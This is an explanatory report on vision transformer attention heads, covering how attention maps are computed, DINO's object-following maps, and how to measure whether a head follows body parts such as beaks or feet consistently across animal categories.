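# Attention heads that follow object parts in vision transformers, and whether they do so across categories

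## How an attention head looks at an image

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into small squares, called patches, and moves information between them through attention heads. Each head learns its own rule for which patches to draw information from. Plots of which patches each head draws from suggest that some heads pick out the same body part, such as an animal's head or beak, across many images. To judge whether they do, and whether one head does so across birds, dogs and lizards, readers need to know what a head computes and what these plots show.

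*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, where the input is a sequence of word pieces. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible, treating each patch as a word.

### From pixels to tokens

A photograph of a bird is first scaled, usually to 224 by 224 pixels. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the model cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector called a token, whose length in a base-size model also happens to be 768. The token keeps the same length throughout the model.

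The tokens alone contain no information about where each patch was in the image, so the model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues adds a learned position vector to every patch. After training, patches that are close together or in the same row or column have similar position vectors. DINOv3, a newer model (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), instead gives each patch coordinates, and the relative position of two patches affects the strength of attention between them. In both models, a head can respond to a patch's position as well as its content, so a head that favours the upper middle of the image may look like one that favours faces.

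The model adds a [CLS] token (short for "class") to the 196 patch tokens, for a total of 197. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the model. Its final state represents the whole image, and a classifier uses it to predict the label. Some newer models, such as DINOv3, add four more tokens called registers, which, like [CLS], don't correspond to any patch.

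The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a small feed-forward network that processes every token separately. Information from one patch can therefore reach another patch or the [CLS] token only through attention. A base-size model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. The small model used in much of the DINO work has 12 layers of 6 heads, a large model has 24 layers of 16, and the biggest DINOv3 model has 40 layers of 32.

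### What one head computes

Write $z_i$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters the attention step. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = z_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = z_i W_K, \qquad v_i = z_i W_V$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what token $i$ seeks, the key $k_i$ what it offers for matching, and the value $v_i$ what it passes on if another token attends to it. In a base-size model each has length $d = 64$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

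$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product of the query and the key, a number that grows as the vectors align, and $s_{ij}$ is the resulting score. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the sum in its denominator runs over all tokens $m$, including token $i$. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large, and large scores would put the softmax in a range where training barely changes anything.

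The weights of one query sum to one, $\sum_j a_{ij} = 1$, because the denominator of each weight is the sum of the numerators for that query.

Suppose an image has only three patches, showing a beak, a wing and some sky, and the dot products of the [CLS] token's query with their keys are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of 0.665 for the beak, 0.245 for the wing and 0.090 for the sky.

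The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen et al., 2023), a tool for plotting queries and keys together, uses this property. If the bird in the example turns away and the beak patch drops out, the scores of the wing and the sky stay at 1 and 0, but their weights rise to 0.731 and 0.269 because the weights must sum to 1. A high weight therefore marks the best match available in the image, which may still be a poor one. A head that attends to beaks will attend to something else in an image without them.

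The head next adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

If the values of the three patches were (4, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the head's output for the [CLS] token in the first case would be 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (2.75, 0.58). Real values have 64 entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

All 12 heads of a layer do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. The model joins their outputs end to end, which restores the length of 768, multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, and adds the product to the vector that token $i$ already had. Splitting that last matrix into one block $W_O^h$ per head $h$ gives an equivalent form:

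$$z_i^{\text{new}} = z_i^{\text{old}} + \sum_{h=1}^{12} o_i^h W_O^h$$

(The model also rescales each token before the attention step, which the formulas here leave out.) Each head adds its own output to a running representation, which also retains what earlier layers added. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head draws from, while values and the output matrix determine what it adds. Since the model learns these matrices separately, knowing which tokens a head draws from does not by itself reveal what it adds.

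Transformers use several heads because a single one would blend everything into one average. With several, a token can collect different kinds of information from different places at once. In their work on translation, Vaswani and colleagues remarked, based on example sentences, that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks".

### Drawing an attention map

An attention map shows the weights of one head as a picture. Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, provide working code for making one. The code runs an image through the model and takes the last layer's weights for the [CLS] token's query, which are 197 numbers per head. It drops the weight that the [CLS] token gives to itself, arranges the remaining 196 in a 14 by 14 grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and lays it over the photograph as a colour scale. The enlargement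 makes the map look smooth, but the underlying data has only one number per patch, and a small bird's beak may fill a single patch or less.

The map depends on which token supplies the query. Each head computes 197 sets of weights for an image, one per token, and a patch on the bird's wing may attend to quite different regions than the [CLS] token does. The [CLS] token is usually used as the query because its vector represents the whole image. Here, "attention map" means the [CLS] token's map for a single head unless another query is specified.

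Some published maps combine several heads. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) averages the weights over all heads of the final layer. This suits the paper's purpose but would hide a head that follows a single part, because averaging a head on the beak with another on the tail would produce something resembling a whole bird. The attention maps in the original vision transformer paper combine all heads and all layers.

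In many later models, a few patches, often in featureless background, can take a disproportionate share of the [CLS] token's attention, leaving the rest of the map too faint to read. Darcet and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large models reuse these patches to store information about the whole image, and they introduced registers to hold that information instead. Baxevanakis and colleagues later found that this proposal did not hold in every detail for every model, but they confirmed that the original DINO model is free of these artifacts. This is one reason DINO's maps look so clean, and why impressions formed from them may not carry over to other models.

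### How the models learn

A head's matrices start out random, and what the head learns to match depends on how it is trained. Four training methods recur in the literature on part heads.

Training on class labels is the oldest of these training methods. The model predicts a category for each image from the final [CLS] vector, and training adjusts the model to reduce its errors. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models this way on up to 303 million images.

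DINO trains a network without labels. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones that cover less than half of the image. DINOv2 adds a task in which the student predicts the content of hidden patches. DINOv3 adds a term that stops the patch vectors from losing local detail during very long training.

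In masked reconstruction, the model learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, for instance by predicting their pixels. MAE and BEiT are the best-known versions. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) note in *Teaching Matters* that the [CLS] token can be just a placeholder in such training. Its attention map therefore may not mean what it means in a classifier.

Image-text matching, the method CLIP uses, trains an image model and a text model together so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors, while mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. Its supervision comes from whatever people wrote about the pictures.

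These methods are still in use. *Growing to See* (2026), for example, pretrains vision transformers both with a DINOv3 recipe and by pixel reconstruction.

### The observation that raised the question

Interest in what single heads attend to owes much to *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), the paper that introduced DINO. Caron, Touvron and colleagues trained a small model on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, without using the labels, and plotted the [CLS] token's attention for the six heads of the last layer. The maps followed the outlines of objects, although nothing in the training marked where objects were.

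One figure gives each head its own colour and overlays the heads' attention maps on the same photograph. The colours fall on different regions, which the caption describes as "different objects or parts". The examples named in the text, a small flag and some partly hidden bushes, are objects in a scene. These maps are finer than usual because the model used patches of 8 by 8 pixels on enlarged images, giving 3,600 patches instead of 196. An appendix shows more maps for images drawn at random from a dataset the model had not trained on, which makes it less likely that the effect was confined to a few well-chosen photographs. Another appendix figure uses different points in an image as the query, and the attention separates one object from another.

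Caron and colleagues measured only how closely attention maps match the outlines of objects. They turned each map into a mask by keeping the most strongly attended patches until these held 60 percent of the total weight (the appendix gives 80 percent for the same results). They then compared the mask with a human-drawn outline of the object, using photographs from the PASCAL VOC12 dataset. They scored the match by Jaccard similarity, which is the area that the mask and outline share divided by the area that either covers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The example masks in the paper come from the best head of each model.

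With 16-pixel patches, DINO scored 45.9 and a model trained on class labels scored 27.3. A model with random weights scored 22.0, so the maps from label training matched the objects only slightly better than those from no training. The gap between DINO and the label-trained model was similar with 8-pixel patches, at 44.7 against 23.7. Three other methods that learn without labels showed the same effect, scoring between 46.3 and 47.8 in the same test. Later writers have tended to repeat the comparison with label training. A review, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), cites 45.9 against 27.3 as evidence that the features contain the layout of the scene and the boundaries of objects.

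Caron and colleagues did not compare the maps with outlines of parts such as heads, legs or beaks, and they did not count how often a given attention head returned to the same part in different images or in different kinds of animal. (Later studies, including one by Walmer and colleagues, have measured DINO's attention heads in more detail.) An attention head that followed a single part would also get a low overlap score. If a bird fills 50 patches and its head fills 5 of them, an attention head whose mask covers exactly those 5 scores 10 (5 shared patches out of the 50 that either the mask or the outline covers), less than half the score of the random weights. DINO's high overlap shows that at least one attention head in the last layer covers whole objects fairly well. The pictures give the impression that other attention heads divide the object into parts, but testing that requires a different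 measurement.

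## What counts as following a part across categories, and how to measure it

An attention head can be said to follow an animal's beak or legs in several senses, some much stricter than others.

### Five claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that an attention head gives the object more weight than the background, relative to area, so that a bird filling a quarter of the image gets well over a quarter of the weight. A stronger claim is that, in a given photograph, the head favors one part of the bird over the rest. Within-category consistency means that the head favors the same part in different photographs of one category, such as robins. Cross-category consistency means that it also favors the corresponding part in other categories, such as horses or lizards. The strongest claim is that a model retrained from a different random start also contains an attention head that does this.

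Each claim can hold while the next one fails. An attention head that spreads all its weight evenly over a robin attends to the object but not to any particular part of it. Another head may attend to whichever part is brightest, so it picks out the beak in one photograph and a leg in the next. A head that responds to the orange of a robin's breast will attend to the breast in every photograph of a robin, but on a horse it may attend to a red saddle blanket. Finally, one training run may produce a head that attends to the faces of robins, horses and lizards, while another run divides that function among three heads, none of which would pass the test alone.

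Head numbers do not correspond between training runs. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads, together with their blocks of the output matrix, does not change the model's behaviour. Head 5 in one model may therefore do what head 9 does in another. After retraining, the claim can only be that each model contains some head that passes the same test.

In this report, a "part head" is an attention head that attends to one part more than expected from the part's area, its position in the frame and the visibility of the whole object. A part head may follow its part in only one category.

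### Which parts correspond

Cross-category consistency also requires deciding which parts are counterparts. A bird's wing and a horse's foreleg are both forelimbs, inherited from a common ancestor, and they attach at roughly the same place on the body, but they look different and have different functions. An anatomist would pair them, while someone going by function might pair the bird's wing with an aeroplane's. In *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of photographs in which annotators outlined each part by hand, birds and aeroplanes have a "wing" label and quadrupeds do not. All classes in a group share the same labels, which for animals are as follows.

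| Group | Labelled parts |
|---|---|
| Quadruped | head, body, foot, tail |
| Biped | head, body, hand, foot, tail |
| Bird | head, body, wing, foot, tail |
| Reptile | head, body, foot, tail |
| Fish | head, body, fin, tail |
| Snake | head, body |

Four of the six groups have feet, so researchers can compare feet across them without further decisions. For wings, hands and fins, they have to choose a rule for which parts count as the same, and the same attention maps can succeed or fail depending on that rule.

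A beak and a muzzle are easier to match, since both surround the mouth and project from the front of the face. The labels above group them together, because both lie inside "head". But coarse labels can make an attention head look consistent when it isn't. An attention head that attends to the beak on birds and the ears on dogs would count as following the animal's head in both. Fine labels can make an attention head look inconsistent just because "beak" and "muzzle" are different words. Listing the counterparts before looking at any maps guards against both errors.

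A snake has no legs for a leg head (an attention head that follows legs) to attend to. The head's attention weights must still sum to one, so they go to the snake's belly, the grass, the [CLS] token itself or, in newer models, the registers. Such images can't show whether the head follows legs consistently, so a study should leave them out of that score, but they can serve as a separate check. If the weights spread thinly over a picture without legs, the head plausibly responds to legs. If they gather where the snake touches the ground, the head may respond to the line where any object meets the ground, which in a photograph of a horse runs past the hooves.

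Close-ups of faces provide very little evidence that an attention head follows faces. If a dog's face fills 150 of the 196 patches, an attention head with no preference would put 77 percent of its weight on the face, and one that put all its weight there would exceed that by a factor of only 1.3. Since the picture shows no legs or tail, we also can't tell whether the attention head would put more weight on the face than on those parts.

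### Measuring attention on a part

Let $a_j$ be the weight that the [CLS] token gives to patch $j$ in one head, after dropping its weight on itself and on any registers and rescaling the other $N$ weights so that they sum to one. Let $m_j$ be the fraction of patch $j$ that lies inside the part's outline, which is 1 in the middle of the part and somewhere between 0 and 1 at its edge. The part share is the total weight on the part:

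$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j m_j$$

The part covers a fraction $R$ of the image, and part enrichment $E$ compares the two:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j, \qquad E = \frac{S}{R}$$

Even attention over the whole image gives every part an enrichment of 1.

Suppose a dog's head covers 20 of 196 patches and gets 45 percent of an attention head's weight, while a horse's head, photographed from further away, covers 8 patches and gets 20 percent. The attention head seems to follow the dog's head more than twice as strongly if we compare part shares, but the dog's head also covers more of its image (10.2 percent, against 4.1 percent for the horse's). Dividing each part share by the fraction of the image covered gives enrichments of 0.45/0.102 = 4.4 for the dog and 0.20/0.041 = 4.9 for the horse, so the attention head follows both about equally relative to their area.

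Enrichment becomes unstable when parts are small. A beak that fills a single patch covers 0.5 percent of the image, and a weight of 5 percent there, perhaps from one stray peak, produces an enrichment of 9.8. A few such images can dominate an average. Reporting the median over images, or averaging the logarithm of enrichment, reduces the problem. Enrichment also has a ceiling of $1/R$, because the share can't exceed 1. The ceiling is 9.8 for the dog's head and 24.5 for the horse's, so even enrichment isn't fully comparable between large and small parts.

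Overlap, the Jaccard similarity that Caron and colleagues computed for whole objects, works for parts as well. With $A$ for the most strongly attended patches that together hold 60 percent of the weight, and $P$ for the patches on the part, it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap P|}{|A \cup P|}$$

where IoU stands for "intersection over union". In the dog's image, set $A$ might contain 30 patches, 18 of them on the head, for an overlap of 18/(30 + 20 − 18) = 0.56. In the horse's image it might contain 40 patches, including all 8 on the head, for an overlap of 8/40 = 0.20. Both cases are compatible with the shares given above. The horse's head scores far lower although the attended set covers all of it, because a set that has to hold 60 percent of the weight is usually much larger than a small part. Keeping exactly as many patches as the part covers would remove some of this dependence on size.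 Walmer and colleagues took their outlines from PartImageNet and used the 60 percent rule, but they measured how well attention matched foreground objects and not how well it matched single parts.

The pointing test uses only the patch with the highest weight and counts a hit if it lies inside the part. Over $n$ images the score is

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j a_j^{(i)} \in P_i\right]$$

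where the bracket contributes 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The test needs no threshold and is easy to explain. It also ignores almost everything in the map: an attention head with 6 percent of its weight on one eye and the rest scattered over a meadow gets full marks for following the face. For that reason it works best next to enrichment, which takes all the weights into account.

### Photographs with marked parts

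All of these measures require photographs with marked parts. PartImageNet has 24,095 from 158 ImageNet classes, 118 of which are non-rigid objects, which in this dataset means animals. Its shared labels make it the most direct resource for cross-category tests. He and colleagues discarded images with more than one suitable object and images where occlusion or an awkward viewpoint left no proper parts to outline. This makes scoring easier, but the animals are more clearly visible than in an ordinary sample of photographs. Horns count as part of the head, but He and colleagues concede that no rule can settle where a head ends and a body begins. They kept the boundary consistent within each group of animals by giving each group its own team of annotators. The bird and reptile teams may still have drawn the line at different places on the neck, so small differences in enrichment between groups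 may come from the annotators.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, extend the idea to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 100 images each and 406,364 part outlines in total. They chose the parts class by class, using Wikidata and asking volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. Most quadrupeds keep the labels head, body, foot and tail. The ram also has a horn label, and the flatworm, which has no obvious parts, is labelled as a single part. The dataset covers a much wider range of animals than PartImageNet, but a researcher has to work out which labels correspond across classes. About 46 percent of the images have only one or two outlines, compared with 22 percent in PartImageNet, and an image with one outlined part allows no comparison between parts. All the images come from ImageNet's training set, so most DINO and label-trained models were trained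 on them, and any consistency found with them still needs testing on new photographs.

PASCAL-Part covers fewer animals in more detail. Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014), in *Detect What You Can*, introduced it with outlines of body parts for six kinds of animal: birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep. The dataset's page, *pascal parts*, lists 20 classes of object and 10,103 images for training and validation, and it gives a bird's beak a label of its own. The labels also distinguish left from right and front from back. Kuruvilla, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PartConcepts*, chose the dataset for this reason, noting that the usual benchmark merges such labels, so that a left hand and a right hand both become "hand". With the original labels one can ask whether an attention head follows all the legs or only the front ones. (Kuruvilla and colleagues trained their own model's attention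 to land on the outlined parts, so its accuracy is no evidence about attention heads that nobody trained in this way.)

CUB-200-2011 covers only birds, with 11,788 photographs of 200 categories. According to Wah, Branson and colleagues in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, several workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk filtered the images and annotations. Each photograph has 15 part locations, marked as points rather than outlines. A point has no area, so part enrichment is undefined unless one draws a fixed-size window around it. The pointing test similarly needs a maximum distance for a hit. The dataset is well suited to testing whether an attention head follows the beak from sparrows to pelicans, but it can't show whether the same head finds a dog's muzzle. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of the images also appear in ImageNet.

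### Ruling out other explanations

Even a head with a high score may not be following parts. Photographers tend to centre their subject and keep it upright, so faces cluster in the upper middle of the frame and feet near the bottom. When Walmer and colleagues averaged the [CLS] token's attention over 5,000 photographs, the later layers of DINO showed blobs in the centre, which they attributed to photographers centring their subjects. Other heads may ignore the image's content altogether. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes such heads as "content-agnostic" and gives the example of a head in which every patch attends to itself whatever the image shows.

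The simplest guard against this is a centre-of-image baseline, the score from always pointing at the middle. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) included one in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, when they compared ways of explaining what image classifiers respond to. On about 20,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, pointing at the middle landed on an object of the right class 27.9 percent of the time. Their own method reached 37.5 percent and the best one they tried reached 51.0 percent, so the baseline achieved more than half the best method's score. On the harder images, where the objects were small and of several classes, the baseline fell to 17.9 percent.

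A better baseline for an attention head is its own average map over many other photographs. If that average map, laid over the picture of the dog, gives an enrichment of 3.0 on the dog's head, then an observed enrichment of 4.4 is only about one and a half times what we would expect from where the attention head usually attends. Cropping the photograph so that the dog sits in a corner directly tests whether the attention head follows content, because its attention should then move with the dog.

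An attention head that covers the whole object and nothing else poses a different problem. Suppose a dog fills 50 of 196 patches and such a head spreads all its weight evenly over them. Every part of the dog then has an enrichment of 196/50 = 3.9, although the head prefers no part to any other. The remedy is to compare parts only within the object's outline:

$$E_{\text{within}} = \frac{S_{\text{part}} / S_{\text{object}}}{R_{\text{part}} / R_{\text{object}}} = \frac{E_{\text{part}}}{E_{\text{object}}}$$

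This ratio is exactly 1 for every part in the case just described. In the earlier example, suppose the whole dog covers 80 patches and gets 85 percent of the weight, while the whole horse covers 60 patches and gets 60 percent. The dog's head then has 53 percent of the weight on the dog and 25 percent of the dog's area, a ratio of 2.1. The horse's head has 33 percent of the weight on the horse and 13 percent of the horse's area, a ratio of 2.5. Both ratios are still above 1, but they are about half the earlier enrichments of 4.4 and 4.9.

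How a study picks its attention heads can matter more than how it scores them. If 12 heads each land on the beak by accident in 10 percent of images, independently of one another, the chance that at least one hits it in a given image is $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72 percent. With all 144 heads of a base-size model, the chance is practically 100 percent. A researcher who shows the best head for each image can therefore present a beak map for almost every image, even if no single head follows beaks. Cross-category consistency is a claim about one head, so the layer and number of the head must stay fixed over all images.

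Fixing the head only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to choose which head to fix. With 144 heads and five parts there are 720 combinations, and if none had a real preference, about 36 would still pass a test at the usual 5 percent threshold. The biggest DINOv3 model has 1,280 heads, so about 320 combinations would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of combinations, which gives 0.00007 for 720 tests. This is often stricter than necessary, since heads in a model may behave alike.

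Shuffling accounts for these similarities. Each round swaps the attention maps among photographs of the same category, keeping all 144 maps of an image together, so that each photograph has maps computed from another one. All 720 scores are then recalculated and the highest is recorded. A thousand rounds give a distribution of the best score that position and luck can produce, and the real best score has to exceed nearly all of it. Shuffling also controls for centring, because the shuffled maps keep the positions each head usually attends to.

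The most convincing test is to choose a head using some kinds of animal and score it on others. For example, a researcher could select the head with the highest enrichment for feet on birds, then report its enrichment only on quadrupeds and reptiles. Enrichment will fall back towards 1 on the new animals if the head was selected by luck, or if it responds to something peculiar to birds' feet, such as thin dark lines against a bright sky. The result should be broken down by category, since a few categories with very strong scores can produce a high average. Evidence should also be counted by category, because a thousand photographs of setters and retrievers establish a lot about dogs but are roughly one observation for the claim that a head works across kinds of animal. Even if a head passes all these controls, its consistency has more than one possible explanation.

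### Background patches that absorb attention

In many later models, the [CLS] token attends heavily to certain background patches, which can distort these measures. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) connected these patches with tokens whose final vectors have a norm, or length, about ten times that of the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, such tokens made up 2.4 percent of the total. They became distinct around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had them. They appeared mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

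Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what these tokens contain. The models correctly located an ordinary token in the patch grid 41.7 percent of the time, but a high-norm one only 22.8 percent of the time. High-norm tokens were much better for identifying the bird in CUB photographs, with 84.9 percent accuracy from one token, compared with 18.6 percent from one ordinary token. The token for a patch of sky can therefore contain little information about the sky and a great deal about the bird, so an attention head that attends to it isn't necessarily ignoring the bird. When they trained models with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared and the attention maps became clean.

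However, excluding high-norm patches doesn't solve the problem. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the large version of DINOv2 has a patch that dominates the attention map without having an unusual norm. Choosing a small model doesn't reliably avoid the problem either, because they also found high-norm tokens in some small models, including one trained with labels. A study therefore has to inspect the attention weights themselves.

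Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm patches in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward network of one layer. They could move the attention peaks to any patch they chose by copying these neurons' activity there. Moving the peaks to an extra blank token outside the image cleaned the attention maps without retraining. Switching the neurons off instead lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 percent, so the model uses what they store. The experiment shows that a strong attention peak can occur at a patch for reasons unrelated to what the patch depicts, and it provides a way to clean up older models before measuring their part heads.

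Attention that collects on a few patches can greatly distort a measurement. Suppose two sky patches absorb 60 percent of the weight in the dog photograph and the other patches keep their proportions. The share on the dog's head drops from 45 to 18 percent, and its enrichment drops from 4.4 to 1.8. If the horse photograph has no such patches, its enrichment stays at 4.9, and the attention head looks inconsistent across the two animals. The pointing test records a miss for the dog. The comparison within the object still gives 2.1, because the dog's head and the rest of the dog lose weight in the same proportion. That comparison would fail if the peak fell on the animal, such as on a smooth flank. Studies of models with registers should also report the weight on the registers. If the registers take 90 percent, the map shows only how the attention head distributes the other 10 percent.

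Clean attention maps also don't show where the information ends up. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, compared the final vector of each patch with the final [CLS] vector and checked whether the most similar patch fell inside a box around the object. It did in 42.7 percent of images for a label-trained vision transformer and in 68.4 percent for a convolutional network, which processes images with small sliding filters instead of attention. Adding registers to the transformer removed the high norms but left the score at 41.5 percent. DINO, which has no high-norm patches, scored 45.3 percent. Shi and colleagues conclude that information about the object spreads into the background during training. Their test resembles the pointing test but measures similarity between vectors instead of attention, so its results don't show what any one attention head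 attends to.

### Eyes and feet in 76 kinds of animal

Fong and Vedaldi also compared two body parts across many kinds of animal, and their experiment is a good model for a study of part heads, although it involved no attention heads. They examined GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. For each photograph they searched for a small region that the network could not do without. A mask $m$ assigns every location $u$ a value between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (left alone), and the search minimises

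$$\lambda \sum_{u} \bigl(1 - m(u)\bigr) + f_c(x_m)$$

Here $x_m$ is the photograph after blurring and $f_c$ is the network's score for the target class $c$. The sum grows with the amount of blurring, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The resulting mask lowers the score as far as possible while blurring as little as possible. Fong and Vedaldi also kept the mask smooth and shifted it slightly at random during the search, because otherwise the search tended to find patterns that no natural blur would produce and that lowered the score through quirks of the network.

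They noticed that faces seemed to matter more than feet in the masks for animals. To test this, they used ImageNet photographs in which annotators had marked the visible eyes and feet of vertebrates. They kept the classes with at least ten images showing both an eye and a foot, which left 3,558 images of 76 classes. They then averaged the mask over a 5-by-5-pixel window around each marked point. The average was lower at the eyes than at the feet in all 76 classes, which means that blurring the eyes lowered the score more.

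The mask value at the feet was on average 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers (25 images), but only 1.07 times for bison (22 images). With so few images, a ratio as close to 1 as the bison's could easily be due to chance. The agreement between classes is much stronger evidence. If each class were independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of 76 out of 76 would be about 1 in $10^{23}$. Related species are not independent, but no plausible correction for that would make the result attributable to chance.

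The design also deals with several of the problems above. Every image had to contain both parts, so neither close-ups of faces nor a general preference for the animal over the background can produce the result. Windows of equal size remove the effect of area. The study made one comparison, stated before the count, and did not search through hundreds of heads for one that fitted. The main gap is that the design does not control for position. Feet are usually nearer the edge of a photograph than eyes are, and each search began with a blurred circle in the middle of the image, so a centre-of-image baseline would have been useful here too.

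The experiment measured how much each part matters to the network's output, which may depend on the whole network. To adapt it to vision transformers, one would replace the mask with the attention map of a single head, selected using other animals, and compare its weight at the eyes with its weight at the feet in every class. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 5 by 5 window touches at most four patches, so each eye or foot would supply only a few attention weights. A result of 76 out of 76 would show that the head attends more to eyes than to feet across many kinds of animal, but not that the classification depends on this attention.

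## What heads in pretrained models attend to

Most measurements of pretrained attention heads concern whole objects. They show which heads follow an animal and in which layers, so they narrow down where heads that follow parts could be. Two studies also measure attention to body parts, one on 200 categories of bird and the other on the faces of people and animals.

### Objects and background

Walmer and colleagues compared six base-size models trained in different ways: CLIP, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, BEiT and a model trained on class labels. MoCo-v3, like DINO, learns without labels by matching different views of a photograph. They took 5,294 photographs from PartImageNet, up to 500 from each of its 11 object groups, and measured how well the [CLS] token's attention overlapped with the whole object. They reported only the best head in each layer.

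In all six models, the best head's overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6 of 12. It then fell in the label-trained model and CLIP, while MoCo, MAE and BEiT produced maps comparable with DINO's. Before that drop, the label-trained model and CLIP were much closer to the other four. Caron and colleagues compared DINO with label training only at the last layer, so their results are little evidence about the heads in the middle of a label-trained network.

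The drop coincided with what Walmer and colleagues call sparse repeating patterns, in which a few patches at seemingly arbitrary positions receive strong attention from many heads at once. The positions change from image to image. Heads that attend mostly to the same few patches can't be following different parts. Walmer and colleagues suspect that layers with these patterns no longer process the layout of the scene and instead compute the final prediction. The description also fits the attention-absorbing patches that Darcet and colleagues reported soon afterwards.

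Walmer and colleagues also found heads in every model that attend from each patch to a neighbour in a fixed direction, such as the patch directly above. In DINO, MoCo, CLIP and the label-trained model, these heads are typically in the first three to six layers. They respond to relative position regardless of what the patches show, which is another reason to look for part heads in later layers.

Reporting the best head in each layer leaves open what the other heads do. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, scored every head for how well it separates objects from background. They used the total attention that patch $j$ receives from all patches, instead of only the attention from the [CLS] token:

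$$r_h(j) = \sum_i a_{ij}^{(h)}$$

For each head $h$ and image, they computed the probability that a random object patch receives more attention than a random background patch. This quantity, the AUROC, is 1 for a head that always favours the object, 0 for one that always favours the background, and 0.5 for one with no preference. Either preference counts as specialisation, so the head's score is

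$$\text{SHS}_h = \max(\text{AUROC}_h,\; 1 - \text{AUROC}_h)$$

The SHS-Index averages this score over images, layers and heads. On COCO photographs, it was 0.626 for a large DINOv2 model and 0.642 for a large DINOv3 model. In DINOv3, the side that a head favours wins about 64 percent of such comparisons on average, a modest preference. The average may combine a few very selective heads with many that have little or no preference.

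He, Li and colleagues report that a head keeps its preference for the object or the background from image to image. The index can't establish this, because it takes the larger of the two values separately for each image, so a head that favours the object in half the images and the background in the rest scores as high as one with a consistent preference. The evidence for stable roles comes from attention maps for individual photographs and a majority vote over images that sorts the heads into two types. The maps come from encoders that He, Li and colleagues trained together with a small language model. They support a stable preference for objects, which is the weakest kind of claim about what a head follows.

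Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, looked for object-centred heads throughout DINO. For each head, they left out the [CLS] token, measured how similar each pair of patches was in its queries, keys and values, and averaged the three results. They then grouped heads with similar patterns and took the group with the most last-layer heads to be the object-centred one.

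On 4,000 COCO photographs, 4 of the 12 heads in the last layer were rarely selected as object-centred, while many heads in layers 8 to 10 were selected. A study that plots only the last layer therefore includes some heads that don't follow objects and misses others that do. The selection rule doesn't force either of these layer results, but it favours the last layer by design, so it can't show that object-centred heads are concentrated there. Rawlekar and colleagues also used the selected heads in an existing method for finding objects without labels, and the share of images in which it located an object rose by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points.

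### Heads that favour the middle of the frame

*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) averaged the attention maps of a large DINOv2 model with registers over the ImageNet validation photographs to see where in the frame each head tends to attend. Most of the 16 heads in the last layer concentrated around the centre. In one photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, every head put at least some attention on the box, which was partly in the middle of the picture.

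This may only reflect where photographers place their subjects, as with DINO's centred maps. Nozawa and colleagues accept that ordinary DINOv2 heads already differ in the content they respond to. They made the heads differ in location as well by adding two terms to the training objective.

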